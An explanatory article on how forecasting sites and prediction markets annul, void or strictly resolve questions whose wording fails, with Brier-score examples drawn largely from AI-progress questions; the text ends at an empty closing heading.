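# Annulled AI Forecasting Questions and Their Effect on Track Records

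## How forecasting questions are scored and what happens when their wording fails

A forecasting platform is a website where people, and more recently AI systems, assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcome is clear. Some platforms, such as Metaculus, collect the probabilities directly. Others are prediction markets, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. If a contract that pays $1 for a Yes outcome trades at 75 cents, the forecast is about 75%. AI is a popular subject on both kinds of site, and readers deciding how far to trust the forecasts usually look at the track record.

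A track record covers only the questions that got an answer. Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules the platform uses to settle it, but sometimes events don't fit them. The platform may then annul the question, which means closing it without a score because its wording or assumptions failed, even though what happened is clear. By one estimate, about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. How much that matters for AI forecasts depends on which questions are annulled and how the scores work.

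### One question from writing to score

Suppose that in January 2025 an author on Metaculus wants to ask how quickly AI is getting better at programming, which is too vague to score. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for criteria that leave little room for discretion. They also recommend the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively whether the event happened. One of the site's examples of a question that has trouble passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because it is unclear how anyone would define such a goal or tell it from another kind.

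So the author writes a narrower question about CodeTest, an imaginary programming benchmark: "Will any AI model score at least 90% on CodeTest before January 1, 2026, according to CodeTest's official leaderboard?" The guidelines also urge authors to think through edge cases and to name a fallback in case the data source stops publishing, but this author forgets the fallback.

The question opens after volunteer moderators review it. From then on, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the wording because people have already forecast on it. Forecasters enter probabilities and revise them as news comes in, and Metaculus combines them into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. One forecaster, Ana, settles on 75%. In October a model reaches 91% on the leaderboard, and a Metaculus administrator resolves the question Yes, which only administrators can do.

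The most common way to score Ana is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

- If Yes: (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625
- If No: (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625

Lower is better. A forecaster's overall Brier score is the mean across questions, and someone who always says 50% gets exactly 0.25. For comparison, Metaculus gives its Community Prediction a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. (Its leaderboards for individual forecasters use other formulas, which give credit for each day that a forecast stands.)

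Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts with a simpler rule, under which your score is the probability you gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. Suppose Ana believes an event has a 75% chance of happening. Her expected score is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 if she reports 75%, but 0.75 if she reports 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.1875 for reporting 75%, compared with 0.25 for reporting 100% and 0.21 for reporting 60%. In general, if she believes the probability is *p* and reports *f*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

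### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, one sorts a forecaster's resolved questions by the probability given and counts the Yes resolutions in each group. Here are 80 questions from an invented forecaster:

| Forecast | Resolved questions | Resolved Yes | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
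| 75% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% |

This person is well calibrated except at 75%, where they are overconfident. Their Brier score for that row is (12 × 0.0625 + 8 × 0.5625) / 20 = 0.2625, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If 60% of some class of questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who says 60% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will resolve Yes. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is why track records tend to report it alongside a calibration chart.

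Each row has few questions. The 75% group has 20, so each question is worth five percentage points, and if three had resolved the other way, the row would have come out at exactly 75%. Published records cover many more questions, but a subset such as "AI questions at around 75%" can be this small.

### When events do not fit the wording

Suppose the maintainers of CodeTest shut its leaderboard down in June. In October a company publishes a score of 93%, and outside researchers reproduce it. Nobody disputes that a model passed 90%, but there is no longer an official leaderboard to list the result. The CodeTest question is now a broken question, meaning that its criteria do not clearly cover what happened.

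Until April 2023, Metaculus used one label, Ambiguous, for every question it could not otherwise resolve. It now uses Ambiguous only when the facts are unclear, because reports conflict or the necessary information never came out. It uses Annulled when the question itself is unclear, even though the facts are known. Metaculus scores neither kind. Older questions labeled Ambiguous could belong to either category, which makes the archive harder to study. One was whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The writer had not known that the feature already existed when the question opened. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, but it looks like an annulment under the present definitions because the facts about Facebook were clear.

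Questions are usually annulled because the outcome was one the question's author did not foresee or because an assumption stopped being true. Metaculus can also annul a question that could realistically end only as Yes or Annulled, never as No. On such a question, a forecaster who thinks the event has a 20% chance should still say 99%, because the forecast will not be scored if the event doesn't happen.

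Metaculus runs conditional questions in pairs, such as "if the bill passes, will X happen?" and "if the bill fails, will X happen?", and automatically annuls the one whose condition isn't met. These annulments have nothing to do with bad wording, so any count of flawed questions has to exclude them. Metaculus has also annulled questions about AI, including *How many people will step down of OpenAI's Executives*, which had 21 forecasters when it was annulled.

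Administrators try other remedies before annulling a question. If a source is defunct or inadequate, Metaculus will by default look for a functional equivalent, unless the question rules that out. This might well save the CodeTest question from annulment. Administrators can also issue a clarification, which changes or adds to the criteria while a question is still open. They are wary of doing so late or in a way that changes the meaning, since it can hurt people who forecast on the earlier reading. For a few very important questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council in advance, a person or group with authority to decide the resolution.

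Prediction markets have a harder problem, because traders have put up stakes and somebody has to receive them.

On Manifold, which uses play money, the person who created a market normally settles it. Manifold's equivalent of annulment is an N/A resolution. According to *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, this reverses every trade, so someone who bought at 40% and sold at 70% weeks ago loses the profit. A creator can instead resolve to a probability, for instance by ruling that what happened "counts as 75% YES". If the criteria are ambiguous and the creator does not act, three moderators can settle the market if they all agree on an interpretation. Otherwise, they resolve it N/A.

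Polymarket, where traders use cryptocurrency, leaves resolution to an outside system called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone can dispute it within two hours by posting the same amount. After a second dispute, holders of UMA's token vote. Polymarket's *Resolution* page in May 2026 listed a rare "Unknown/50-50" result, in which Yes and No tokens each pay $0.50. The unofficial Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* says this result is for outcomes nobody can verify, and voters should not use it as a compromise when the wording is unclear. By that reading, the CodeTest market would have to resolve to Yes or No. Polymarket can add context to the rules after trading starts, but cannot change the question's fundamental intent.

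Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In a November 2024 filing with the regulator, it gave itself the power to allocate a fair payout when it cannot determine whether a contract's criteria were met. Under the January 2025 rulebook, Kalshi may settle at the last traded price. If there is no such price or it seems unfair, an internal committee sets the split. Kalshi may also replace a data source that becomes unavailable. DeFi Rate reported in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that Kalshi added a rule in March 2026 for contracts about a person who dies before expiry. These contracts now settle at the last price before the death.

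The nearest example of a voided question for Good Judgment Open, the public site of a company that grew out of Tetlock's research, comes from the company's partner, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *When will Joe Biden cease to be president of the United States?* (2021) carries a notice that an administrator voided the question. This shows that the partner's site has voided a question, but it doesn't establish Good Judgment Open's own rule.

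Platforms can resolve questions about the same event differently. Before the February 2026 Super Bowl, traders on both Kalshi and Polymarket bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at halftime. She came on stage, danced and mouthed the lyrics, but had no microphone. The law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* reports that Polymarket resolved its market Yes, while Kalshi settled its halftime market, which had over $47 million in trades, at the last price, paying 26 cents to Yes holders and 74 cents to No holders.

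Someone who had bought Yes at 75 cents would therefore have received a dollar on Polymarket and 26 cents on Kalshi. A 50-50 resolution would have paid 50 cents, and a Manifold-style N/A would have returned the 75 cents. Market prices are also hard to score, because several of these settlements have no Yes or No outcome. An analyst can drop such markets or treat the payout as the outcome, but the second option gives odd results. Against an outcome of 0.5, a 75% forecast scores (0.75 − 0.5)² = 0.0625, the same score it would get if the question had resolved Yes.

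### Changing a resolution afterwards

Re-resolution means replacing a question's published resolution with another. Metaculus allows it for errors, and some questions provide for it from the start. For example, an election question might resolve when the race is first called, to give forecasters quick feedback, and re-resolve if the final count shows a different winner.

Under its June 2025 competition rules, Metaculus generally does not change prizes or official placements that it has already announced, though it keeps the discretion to pay extra. Correcting a question can therefore change a forecaster's scores without changing their official placement. Anyone comparing AI systems with people by their tournament results needs to know whether those results are scores or official placements.

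Manifold moderators may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but they leave it alone if the creator's reading is even weakly defensible. On Polymarket, an accepted proposal is final once the challenge window has passed, according to the Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. Kalshi's practice has varied. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* lists one dispute after which Kalshi paid affected users the full $1. It also lists a dispute over the audience figures for the 2025 Oscars, in which Kalshi maintained that its resolution was correct and did not reverse it.

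### Three ways to settle a broken question

With the leaderboard gone and no agreed replacement, the administrators have three courses open to them with the CodeTest question.

They can annul the question because it assumed a leaderboard that no longer exists. They can apply the criteria literally and resolve it No, because the criteria required a score on the official leaderboard and none appeared there before the deadline. Or they can follow the question's intent, which was to find out whether a model would reach 90%, and resolve it Yes because one did.

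More careful drafting would have helped here, but it has a drawback. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the more precisely an author specifies the criteria, the more likely the criteria are to drift from the headline question that people wanted answered. The leaderboard clause is a small example. The author added it to prevent arguments about whose test results to believe, but it was the clause that failed.

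Ana's 75% forecast and the model's score of 93% are the same however the administrators resolve the question, but her Brier score is 0.0625 if they follow the intent and 0.5625 if they apply the letter. If they annul the question, she receives no score. If she has nine other resolved questions with a mean Brier score of 0.15, her published average becomes 0.141 under the intent or 0.191 under the letter, and stays at 0.150 after an annulment. A forecaster who said 25% would score 0.5625 under the intent and 0.0625 under the letter. In a calibration table, the question counts as a Yes in Ana's 75% row under the intent, counts as a No under the letter, and does not appear if annulled.

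## The case for annulling a question that no longer fits events

Metaculus concedes that annulments are "disappointing and unsatisfying" but defends them mainly as fair. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters read the terms and, by taking part, agree to have their accuracy judged by those terms. When events fall outside the terms, any score rests on a rule some forecasters never agreed to.

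Metaculus still follows a question's written text whenever a reasonable interpretation allows, rather than annulling often. The background notes on a question page only give context, and the resolution criteria override them if the two conflict. Common sense can also settle what the text leaves unclear. Metaculus gives the hypothetical question "Will a nuclear detonation occur in a Japanese City by 2030?" A completely literal reading might count the bombings of 1945, but no careful reader would take it that way, so there is no reason to annul the question.

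### When careful readers disagree

Suppose 11 people are still forecasting on CodeTest after its leaderboard shuts down in June. Six think that only an official listing can count, and give 5%. The other five think that any well-documented score will do, and give 80%. Their Brier scores depend on which reading the administrators adopt:

| Forecaster's reading | Forecast | Score if resolved No | Score if resolved Yes |
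|---|---|---|---|
| Only an official listing counts | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Any well-documented score counts | 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Either way, one group gets a very bad score for misjudging what the administrators would decide, even if it judged AI progress well. Metaculus says these forecasters do badly "through no fault of their own".

The ambiguity also distorts the crowd forecast. Metaculus publishes a median, and if all 11 people count equally, the median is 5%. If one of the six switches to the other reading, the median jumps to 80%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The mean is about 39%, which matches neither reading. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that ambiguity harms people who use forecasts to make decisions as well as the forecasters. Annulment removes the unfair scores, but it doesn't help anyone who has already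 relied on the forecast.

Something like this may have happened with forecasts about the war in Ukraine. The blog post *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) compared two nearly identical questions about whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv. Metaculus' crowd gave 92%, while traders on Insight, a real-money prediction market, gave 52%. The only difference the post found was that Insight required two media sources and Metaculus one, which hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 40 percentage points. Insight's traders were not generally far from other forecasters, since they were close to Polymarket on another question in the same post, about Putin (79.5% against 76%). Still, the two crowds may have disagreed about the war itself.

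There is better evidence that forecasters doubted the wording itself. On May 8, Metaculus (2022) opened a side question on whether the Kyiv question would resolve ambiguously, and the final forecast from its 28 forecasters was 50%. The main question, Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?*, did resolve Ambiguous, with 760 forecasters and a final crowd forecast of 25%. It therefore added nothing to a forecaster's record, whether they had said 92% or 25%.

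An alternative to annulment is to fix the wording once somebody notices the problem. Metaculus is most willing to do this when a question has just opened, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the fix adds detail without much changing the meaning. How much a late fix hurts scores depends on how long the earlier forecasts stood. Under Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament*, for instance, scores average accuracy over the whole time a question is open.

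Take a question that is open for 100 days and resolves No. A forecaster stands at 80% until the administrators clarify that only an official listing counts, then drops to 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, apply a Brier score to each day and average:

- Clarification after 5 days: 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.034
- Clarification after 80 days: 0.80 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.513

The second forecaster changed their mind just as promptly as the first, but scores about 15 times worse. Metaculus thinks annulment is often the only fair option in this situation.

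The comparison with contracts is imperfect because parties who disagree about a contract's meaning can go to a court that had no part in writing it. Metaculus' moderators review and edit questions before they open, and its administrators later decide whether the wording was clear enough to score. The Bridgewater rules give Metaculus "sole and absolute discretion" over resolutions. The rules also require it to avoid ambiguous and annulled resolutions as far as possible, which limits that discretion somewhat, but forecasters have to trust the company to apply this requirement evenly.

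### Gaps and failed assumptions

Metaculus gives three common grounds for annulment: underspecified questions, subverted assumptions and imbalanced outcomes. The examples below are older questions that Metaculus labeled Ambiguous, and the ground that applies to each is inferred from its wording.

A question is underspecified when its criteria don't cover what happened. Metaculus argues that even good authors will write some underspecified questions, because they would have to anticipate every possible future to avoid it, which is harder for questions about the more distant future. *Best practices for question writing*, an independent guide, also lists underspecification as a common failure. It treats ambiguous terms as a separate problem, giving the example of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which has many meanings.

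Even a question about an official statistic can have a gap. Metaculus' *What will the Federal Reserves' Industrial Production Index be for November 2021* asked for a figure covering semiconductors and related products. The median forecast was about 210, and forecasters gave only a 0.6% chance to anything below 185. An index like this measures output relative to a base year, which is set at 100. Suppose that the statisticians switch to a new base year, one in which output stood at 140 on the old scale. The same output that used to read 210 now reads 210 / 140 × 100 = 150. If the criteria don't say which scale to use, a forecaster who got the output of American chip factories exactly right could receive a terrible score because of a change in units. (In a case this simple, administrators could convert the number back. They can't always do that if the agency has also changed what it measures.)

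Metaculus's examples of assumptions that can be subverted are that a data source will keep its methods, that an organization will publish information, and that an event will unfold in a certain way. The second seems to fit the question *Will a technical problem be identified as the cause of the crash* (2022), about China Eastern Airlines Flight 5735. The question closed in June 2022 with the crowd forecast at 15% and resolved Ambiguous that November.

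The question assumed that investigators would name a cause. According to Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026), Chinese authorities had still not released a final report, citing national security. Resolving the question No because nobody had identified a technical problem would arguably fit the wording of its title, but it would reward a forecaster who expected secrecy just as much as one who correctly thought the aircraft was sound. It would also penalize someone who had good reason to suspect a fault but overestimated the investigators' openness.

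This question could also count as Ambiguous under the present definitions, because the facts were unclear in 2022. Metaculus acknowledges that some cases fit more than one category. Bloomberg has since reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the fuel supply to both engines was deliberately cut off at 29,000 feet. The crowd's 15% now looks like a good forecast, with a Brier score of 0.0225 if the answer was No, but it gets no credit. The new evidence doesn't clearly justify re-resolving the question, since Metaculus describes re-resolution as a remedy for resolutions that were wrong on the information available at the time.

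### Questions that can only end as Yes or annulled

Metaculus accepts that some questions lean toward one answer, as long as there is a clear way to reach both. For example, a question leans toward No if it takes a lot of proof or research to show that the event happened. A question with no clear way to reach No is a problem.

Metaculus' *Will any prediction market cause users to lose at least $1M* (2020) may have been easier to resolve Yes than No. A loss that large would probably make the news, and Metaculus could then resolve the question Yes. To establish No, somebody would have to check every prediction market in the world and decide what counts as causing a loss. That would take far longer than the roughly 15 minutes of administrator effort that Metaculus' *Question writing* guidelines allow for most questions. If administrators treat a lack of reports as a No, the question is biased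 toward No. If they insist on proof that no such loss occurred, the question can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. The crowd forecast was 26% when the question resolved Ambiguous.

If Metaculus will annul the question when no loss turns up, a forecaster who gives such a loss a 20% chance does best to say 99%, as explained earlier. The expected Brier penalties, which come only from the Yes case, show how strong the temptation is:

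- Reporting 20%: 0.20 × (1 − 0.20)² = 0.128
- Reporting 99%: 0.20 × (1 − 0.99)² = 0.00002

On a normal question, reporting 99% would carry an expected penalty of 0.784, because the forecaster would usually be badly wrong. On the flawed question, it carries almost no expected penalty. If enough people notice the flaw, the page will show a forecast near 99% for an event that they all consider unlikely. Metaculus worries about this bias. The flaw also creates an incentive problem, because forecasters who exploited it would score better than those who reported what they believed.

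Annulling the question solves this problem only if Metaculus does so regardless of the outcome. If it annuls when no loss appears but resolves Yes when one does, it creates the same payoffs as in the calculation above. So Metaculus should annul a question like this even if the event happens, even though forecasters who predicted it will lose their good scores.

Manifold's moderators faced a similar choice in 2024, according to a commenter called travis on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*. A market on who would win the US presidential election had a fixed list of candidates, so nobody could add Kamala Harris when Joe Biden dropped out. The moderators decided to resolve it N/A only if Harris won, and changed the title to match. Under that rule, somebody who bet on Donald Trump would be paid if Trump won and get their money back if Harris won. Because this removed the main way to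 lose, Trump's price should rise toward 100% whatever traders think of the race. Another proposal was to resolve the market N/A no matter who won, which would have avoided this problem but would also have cancelled everyone's trades.

In the post, dreev mostly argues against N/A but comes close to Metaculus' view on this point, writing that N/A may be the least unfair result if the ambiguity was no more likely to arise under one outcome than under another. The CodeTest case would meet that condition if the leaderboard closed because the maintainers ran out of money, but not if they closed it because AI models were about to max out the benchmark. Administrators may not know why the leaderboard closed.

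### The scratched horse

Annulment can also keep a forecast focused on what people wanted to know. In the same discussion, travis mentioned a Manifold market on whether the horse Forte would win the 2023 Kentucky Derby. Forte was scratched (withdrawn) on the morning of the race. According to travis, bookmakers commonly void bets on a scratched horse because bettors want to bet on which horse is fastest and care little about which might drop out.

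The annulment rule changes what the odds mean. Say Horse A has a 30% chance of winning its race if it runs, but a 20% chance of being scratched. Horse B, in a different race, has a 25% chance of winning and is certain to run. If a scratch voids the bet, the forecasts should be 30% for A and 25% for B. If a scratch counts as a loss, A's forecast falls to 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%, below B's. That would mislead someone comparing how likely each horse is to win if it runs, because A's forecast now includes the risk of a scratch.

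Travis made a similar point about a baseball game that bad weather had postponed by a day. The delay might change the starting pitchers, and people betting on baseball don't want to be betting partly on the weather.

Another user, Primer, disagreed about Forte, arguing that the answer was clearly No because the question was whether the horse would win, and it did not. After hearing about the custom in racing, Primer said they could see why travis expected a different resolution. Travis also conceded that a market opened long before a race is clearly about whether the horse will both start and win, so voiding it would be a mistake. Whether a horse will start and win and whether it will win if it starts are both legitimate questions, and the author has to make clear which one the market is about.

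The case for annulment is strongest when the question states its condition explicitly. Metaculus' *If Erdoğan loses the 2023 presidential election, will he abdicate the presidency?* had a crowd forecast of 75% when it ended. Erdoğan won, so Metaculus annulled it. Resolving it No would have given anyone who forecast 75% a Brier score of 0.5625 for a prediction about a situation that never arose. Eliza, another commenter on the Manifold post, sometimes announces in advance that she will resolve a question N/A if a particular unlikely event happens, because she wants to know whether A or B will happen and traders find it hard to price in a remote third possibility. Dreev agreed that this is fine as long as the rule doesn't bias the price.

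Annulment is harder to justify when administrators have to add a condition that the question did not state. Metaculus annulled *Will Alexei Navalny be released from prison before 2033?*, which had a median forecast of 1%. Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in prison in February 2024. If Metaculus annulled the question because he died, it in effect read the question as "Will Navalny be released, assuming he lives?" But death was one of the most foreseeable reasons he might never be released, and some of the people who said 1% may well have had it in mind. Annulment treated them the same as more hopeful forecasters, who must have existed because the mean forecast was 11.6%. A No resolution would have given a 1% forecast an almost perfect score of 0.0001 and counted against the more hopeful forecasts.

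### Complaints from forecasters who were wrong

The Navalny question shows the main risk of annulment, which is that it can spare forecasters the penalty for bad forecasts. A forecaster facing a heavy penalty has a reason to look for ambiguity, and it is easy to find in almost any question. On a prediction market, demanding N/A can even be a deliberate strategy.

If nobody raised a problem with a question's criteria while it was open to forecasting, Metaculus holds later complaints to a higher standard of evidence. This applies to claims that a closed question was worded unclearly and to claims that a resolved question was resolved incorrectly. The rule partly addresses the problem of forecasters who notice a flaw but mention it only after losing, because it makes waiting riskier. It also encourages people to speak up early, when a clarification would do little damage to anyone's score.

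Metaculus doesn't say how much higher the standard is, and the rule can also apply to honest complaints. Forecasting on the question about prediction market losses closed in February 2022, eleven months before it was due to resolve. If an event between those dates exposed a gap in the wording, nobody could have pointed it out while the question was open, but the higher standard would still apply.

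The rule also doesn't stop someone from raising an ambiguity early as insurance. A forecaster can post a comment about unclear wording in the first week and bring it up again only if the forecast goes badly. The complaint passes Metaculus' test because it was timely.

The harder problem can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a question's wording is slightly loose and most forecasters expect Yes. If the event happens as expected, hardly anybody will reread the criteria. If it doesn't, many disappointed forecasters will, and some will find a real flaw that meets even a high standard of evidence. The administrators could judge every complaint fairly and still annul more often after a No, because they would receive more valid complaints. To prevent this, they would have to check the wording just as closely when the result is the one most forecasters expected.

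## The case for applying the written criteria strictly

Strict administrators resolve a question Yes or No whenever its text supports an answer, even an awkward one. They would resolve the CodeTest question No, because the official leaderboard never listed a qualifying score. This approach makes complaints from disappointed forecasters less of a problem, because they can't get a question annulled just by showing that its author failed to foresee something.

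The main argument for applying the written criteria strictly is that the text is the only thing every forecaster could see. Metaculus states as a first principle that people should understand, before and after the event, which outcomes count. If administrators depart from the text when they dislike the result, forecasters have to predict the administrators' decisions as well as AI progress. Someone with a large stake in a CodeTest market might learn more by studying how its creator resolved earlier markets than by studying programming models, and the market price would become a worse guide to AI progress.

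A strict reading can still allow for obvious mistakes. In the comments on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, travis described a market on whether the Wizards would win a basketball game in Detroit, but the Warriors were playing there that day. Traders recognized the typo and bid the price up. The Warriors won, and the market resolved Yes without dispute.

Metaculus also follows the written criteria when it can, so it disagrees with strict readers mostly about questions whose assumptions stop being true. The Metaculus question *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Metaculus annulled it on January 20, 2025, with the crowd forecast at 90%, probably because President Trump revoked an executive order that day that required developers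 to report training runs of that size.

The deadline was still almost a year away. Unless the criteria ruled it out, a strict administrator could have left the question open and resolved it No if the government never made such a finding. A 90% forecast would then have scored 0.81 and a 30% forecast 0.09. A presidential election was due while the question was open, so a forecaster might have chosen 30% with exactly this kind of policy change in mind, and annulment gave them no credit for that.

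### What annulment throws away

Dreev admits that working out the fairest resolution can be exhausting, but thinks creators should treat N/A as a last resort. One objection to resolving a question N/A is that it discards people's work. For example, Metaculus annulled a question about when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, after it had drawn 185 forecasters and 97 comments.

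A defender of annulment could answer that the forecast itself is the useful product, and that people could read it the whole time the question was open. Dreev accepts this but worries about future questions, because forecasters who think an N/A is at all likely have less reason to put in the work that makes forecasts accurate.

Suppose Ana would say 60% after a quick look at a question, but an evening of research would lead her to a well-founded 75%. The research improves her expected Brier score by (0.75 − 0.60)² = 0.0225. If the question has a 30% chance of being annulled whatever the outcome, the expected improvement falls to 0.7 × 0.0225 ≈ 0.016. She should still report 75% if she does the research, since random annulment doesn't reward exaggeration. But with less to gain, she may decide to spend the evening on something else.

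The loss of incentive would be small at the 8% annulment rate estimated for Metaculus as a whole. It matters more for questions that look likely from the start to be annulled.

Dreev also objects to promising N/A in advance in markets meant to guide a decision. Say you ask whether you would be happy with Apple's VR headset, and you promise to resolve N/A if you decide not to buy it because the price in the market is low. A trader who thinks you have only a 10% chance of liking the headset has little reason to push the market price that low. If the trader succeeds, you don't buy the headset and the trader only gets a refund, but if the price recovers and you buy the headset and love it, the trader loses money. The market price therefore tends to stay too high.

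Another commenter, Sailfish, replied that conditional markets need N/A. Reading the criteria strictly offers no obvious alternative, because if you never buy the headset, no wording can establish whether you would have liked it. Dreev also accepts N/A in some other cases, such as when a creator changes the criteria after people have bet and any resolution would be unfair to somebody.

These arguments favor resolving the market rather than voiding it. They don't show that the resolution should follow the letter of the criteria, and dreev would often prefer to resolve an unclear case to a probability.

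### Bets with a refund built in

Dreev's most serious objection is that N/A can be a way to cheat. You could create a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and put all your money on Yes. If aliens arrive, you resolve the market Yes and collect. If they don't, you start raising concerns about fairness, such as that the question never said the aliens had to be extraterrestrial. Once enough people are arguing, you suggest that the fairest thing is to give everyone their money back.

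Dreev gives no figures, but suppose you spend 1,000 mana (Manifold's play money) on Yes shares at 2% each. That buys 50,000 shares, and the traders on the other side pay 49,000 mana for the matching No shares:

| | Aliens arrive | No aliens, market resolves No | No aliens, market resolves N/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| You, holding Yes | +49,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Traders holding No | −49,000 | +1,000 | 0 |

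If people who bet on aliens can always get an N/A when none come, they can't lose. The traders who bet against them risk 49,000 mana with no chance of a profit, even when they are right. Returning everyone's money is therefore not neutral, because it gives these traders nothing for the risk they took.

A trader who did not create the market can try something similar. In the comments, JoshuaWilkes described a creator who knows how they will settle the likely cases but has written the criteria loosely. A new trader notices an ambiguity and, without asking, bets on whichever reading pays more, planning to demand an N/A if the creator rules the other way.

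The demand doesn't have to succeed every time for this to pay. Suppose Yes costs 30 cents and the trader thinks there is a 20% chance that the creator will rule Yes. The expected profit in cents is:

- No chance of N/A: 0.20 × 70 − 0.80 × 30 = −10
- N/A half the time when the ruling would have been No: 0.20 × 70 − 0.80 × 0.5 × 30 = +2

The trader breaks even by getting an N/A in about 42% of the cases where the ruling would otherwise go against them. A moderator who gives in to roughly half of such demands therefore makes an otherwise losing bet profitable on average, and the price will drift toward the reading the creator never intended.

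Dreev replied that traders should ask clarifying questions before they bet, and that a trader's demand for N/A is a strong signal not to grant it. But the creator's answers are public, and JoshuaWilkes pointed out that if a trader thinks a market is badly mispriced and asks the creator to confirm their reading of the question, somebody else may see the answer first and take the profit. Another commenter makes a first bet that allows for the chance of having misread the question, and accepts the loss if they did.

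Traders discuss the criteria while a market is open. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, they debated whether a new model could qualify by solving the problems from the most recent contest, as long as it hadn't seen them. One thought this would be fair but said the decision was up to "Paul / Eliezer", the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose bet had inspired the market. Anyone reading the comments could see the point was unsettled and bet accordingly.

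### Traders with positions in more than one market

A refund restores the position of someone who placed one bet and held it, but it can badly hurt someone who used bets in several markets to offset one another. Suppose two sites run markets on whether a model will reach 90% on CodeTest, with Yes at 40 cents on the first and No at 50 cents on the second. A trader who buys one of each pays 90 cents and receives a dollar whether or not the model reaches 90%, provided both markets resolve the same way.

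Now suppose the first site voids its market and refunds the 40 cents, while the second resolves normally:

- A model reaches 90%: the No contract pays nothing, and the trader loses 50 cents overall.
- No model reaches 90%: the No contract pays a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents overall.

A safe profit of 10 cents has become a bet on AI progress, which the trader may have had no opinion about. This also affects people who only read the forecasts, because trades like this one bring prices on different sites closer together. One commenter on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* complained that N/A makes it much harder to write arbitrage bots, programs that look for these price gaps.

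Traders can partly protect themselves by holding thousands of small positions, so that lucky and unlucky surprises should roughly cancel, and by waiting for wider price gaps to cover the remaining risk. This works less well if one event voids many markets at once, as the closure of a popular AI leaderboard might. The commenter TheoSpears suggested opening a side market on whether the original will resolve N/A, so that traders could hedge. Dreev guessed that this wouldn't help much.

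Strict reading doesn't always protect this trader either. If the first site requires an official listing and resolves No, while the second accepts any well-documented score and resolves Yes, both contracts are worthless and the trader loses all 90 cents. That is worse than the loss from an N/A, but the trader could have discovered the risk by comparing the two sets of rules. Predicting whether an administrator will void a market is much harder.

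### Right about AI, wrong about the question

The main drawback of strictness is that it can give a bad score to someone who foresaw the development itself. This has happened with AI questions on Metaculus. In one case from 2021 or earlier, researchers met a question's technical specification but had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required. This caught out forecasters who had expected the advance. If such a requirement makes a Yes or No question resolve No, those forecasters score worse than people who thought the technology was years away.

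A journal requirement discourages companies from satisfying a question with a press release. But submission alone is weak evidence, because nobody has reviewed the paper yet. Whether a lab submits to journals also depends on habits that have little to do with AI progress.

The details also mattered for a forecast about video games. Researchers had asked experts when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. AI Impacts' *Atari early* (2020) considered whether Agent57, a system from Google's DeepMind, had already done this. Agent57 had played only 57 of the hundreds of Atari 2600 games. It was compared with human players who had two hours to practice and were apparently not top-level, since a quick online search found higher scores for a few of the games.

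A strict reader might say that the milestone had not arrived. However, the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so AI Impacts had to ask both whether DeepMind had met the milestone and whether it could have. Applying the literal wording therefore requires a judgment about how Agent57's makers would have fared with a few hundred more games.

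Literal wording can also produce a surprising Yes. The Metaculus question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020) resolved Yes in March 2022, nearly four years before the deadline. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A similar question stood at only 15% because it required a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every input.

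The first question presumably resolved Yes because of a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time and so needs much less computing power than a dense model of the same size. A forecaster who said 10% in 2020 because a dense model that large would be too expensive may have been right about the cost, but would have scored 0.81 for overlooking that the title didn't specify a dense model.

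### The reply that traders could read the rules

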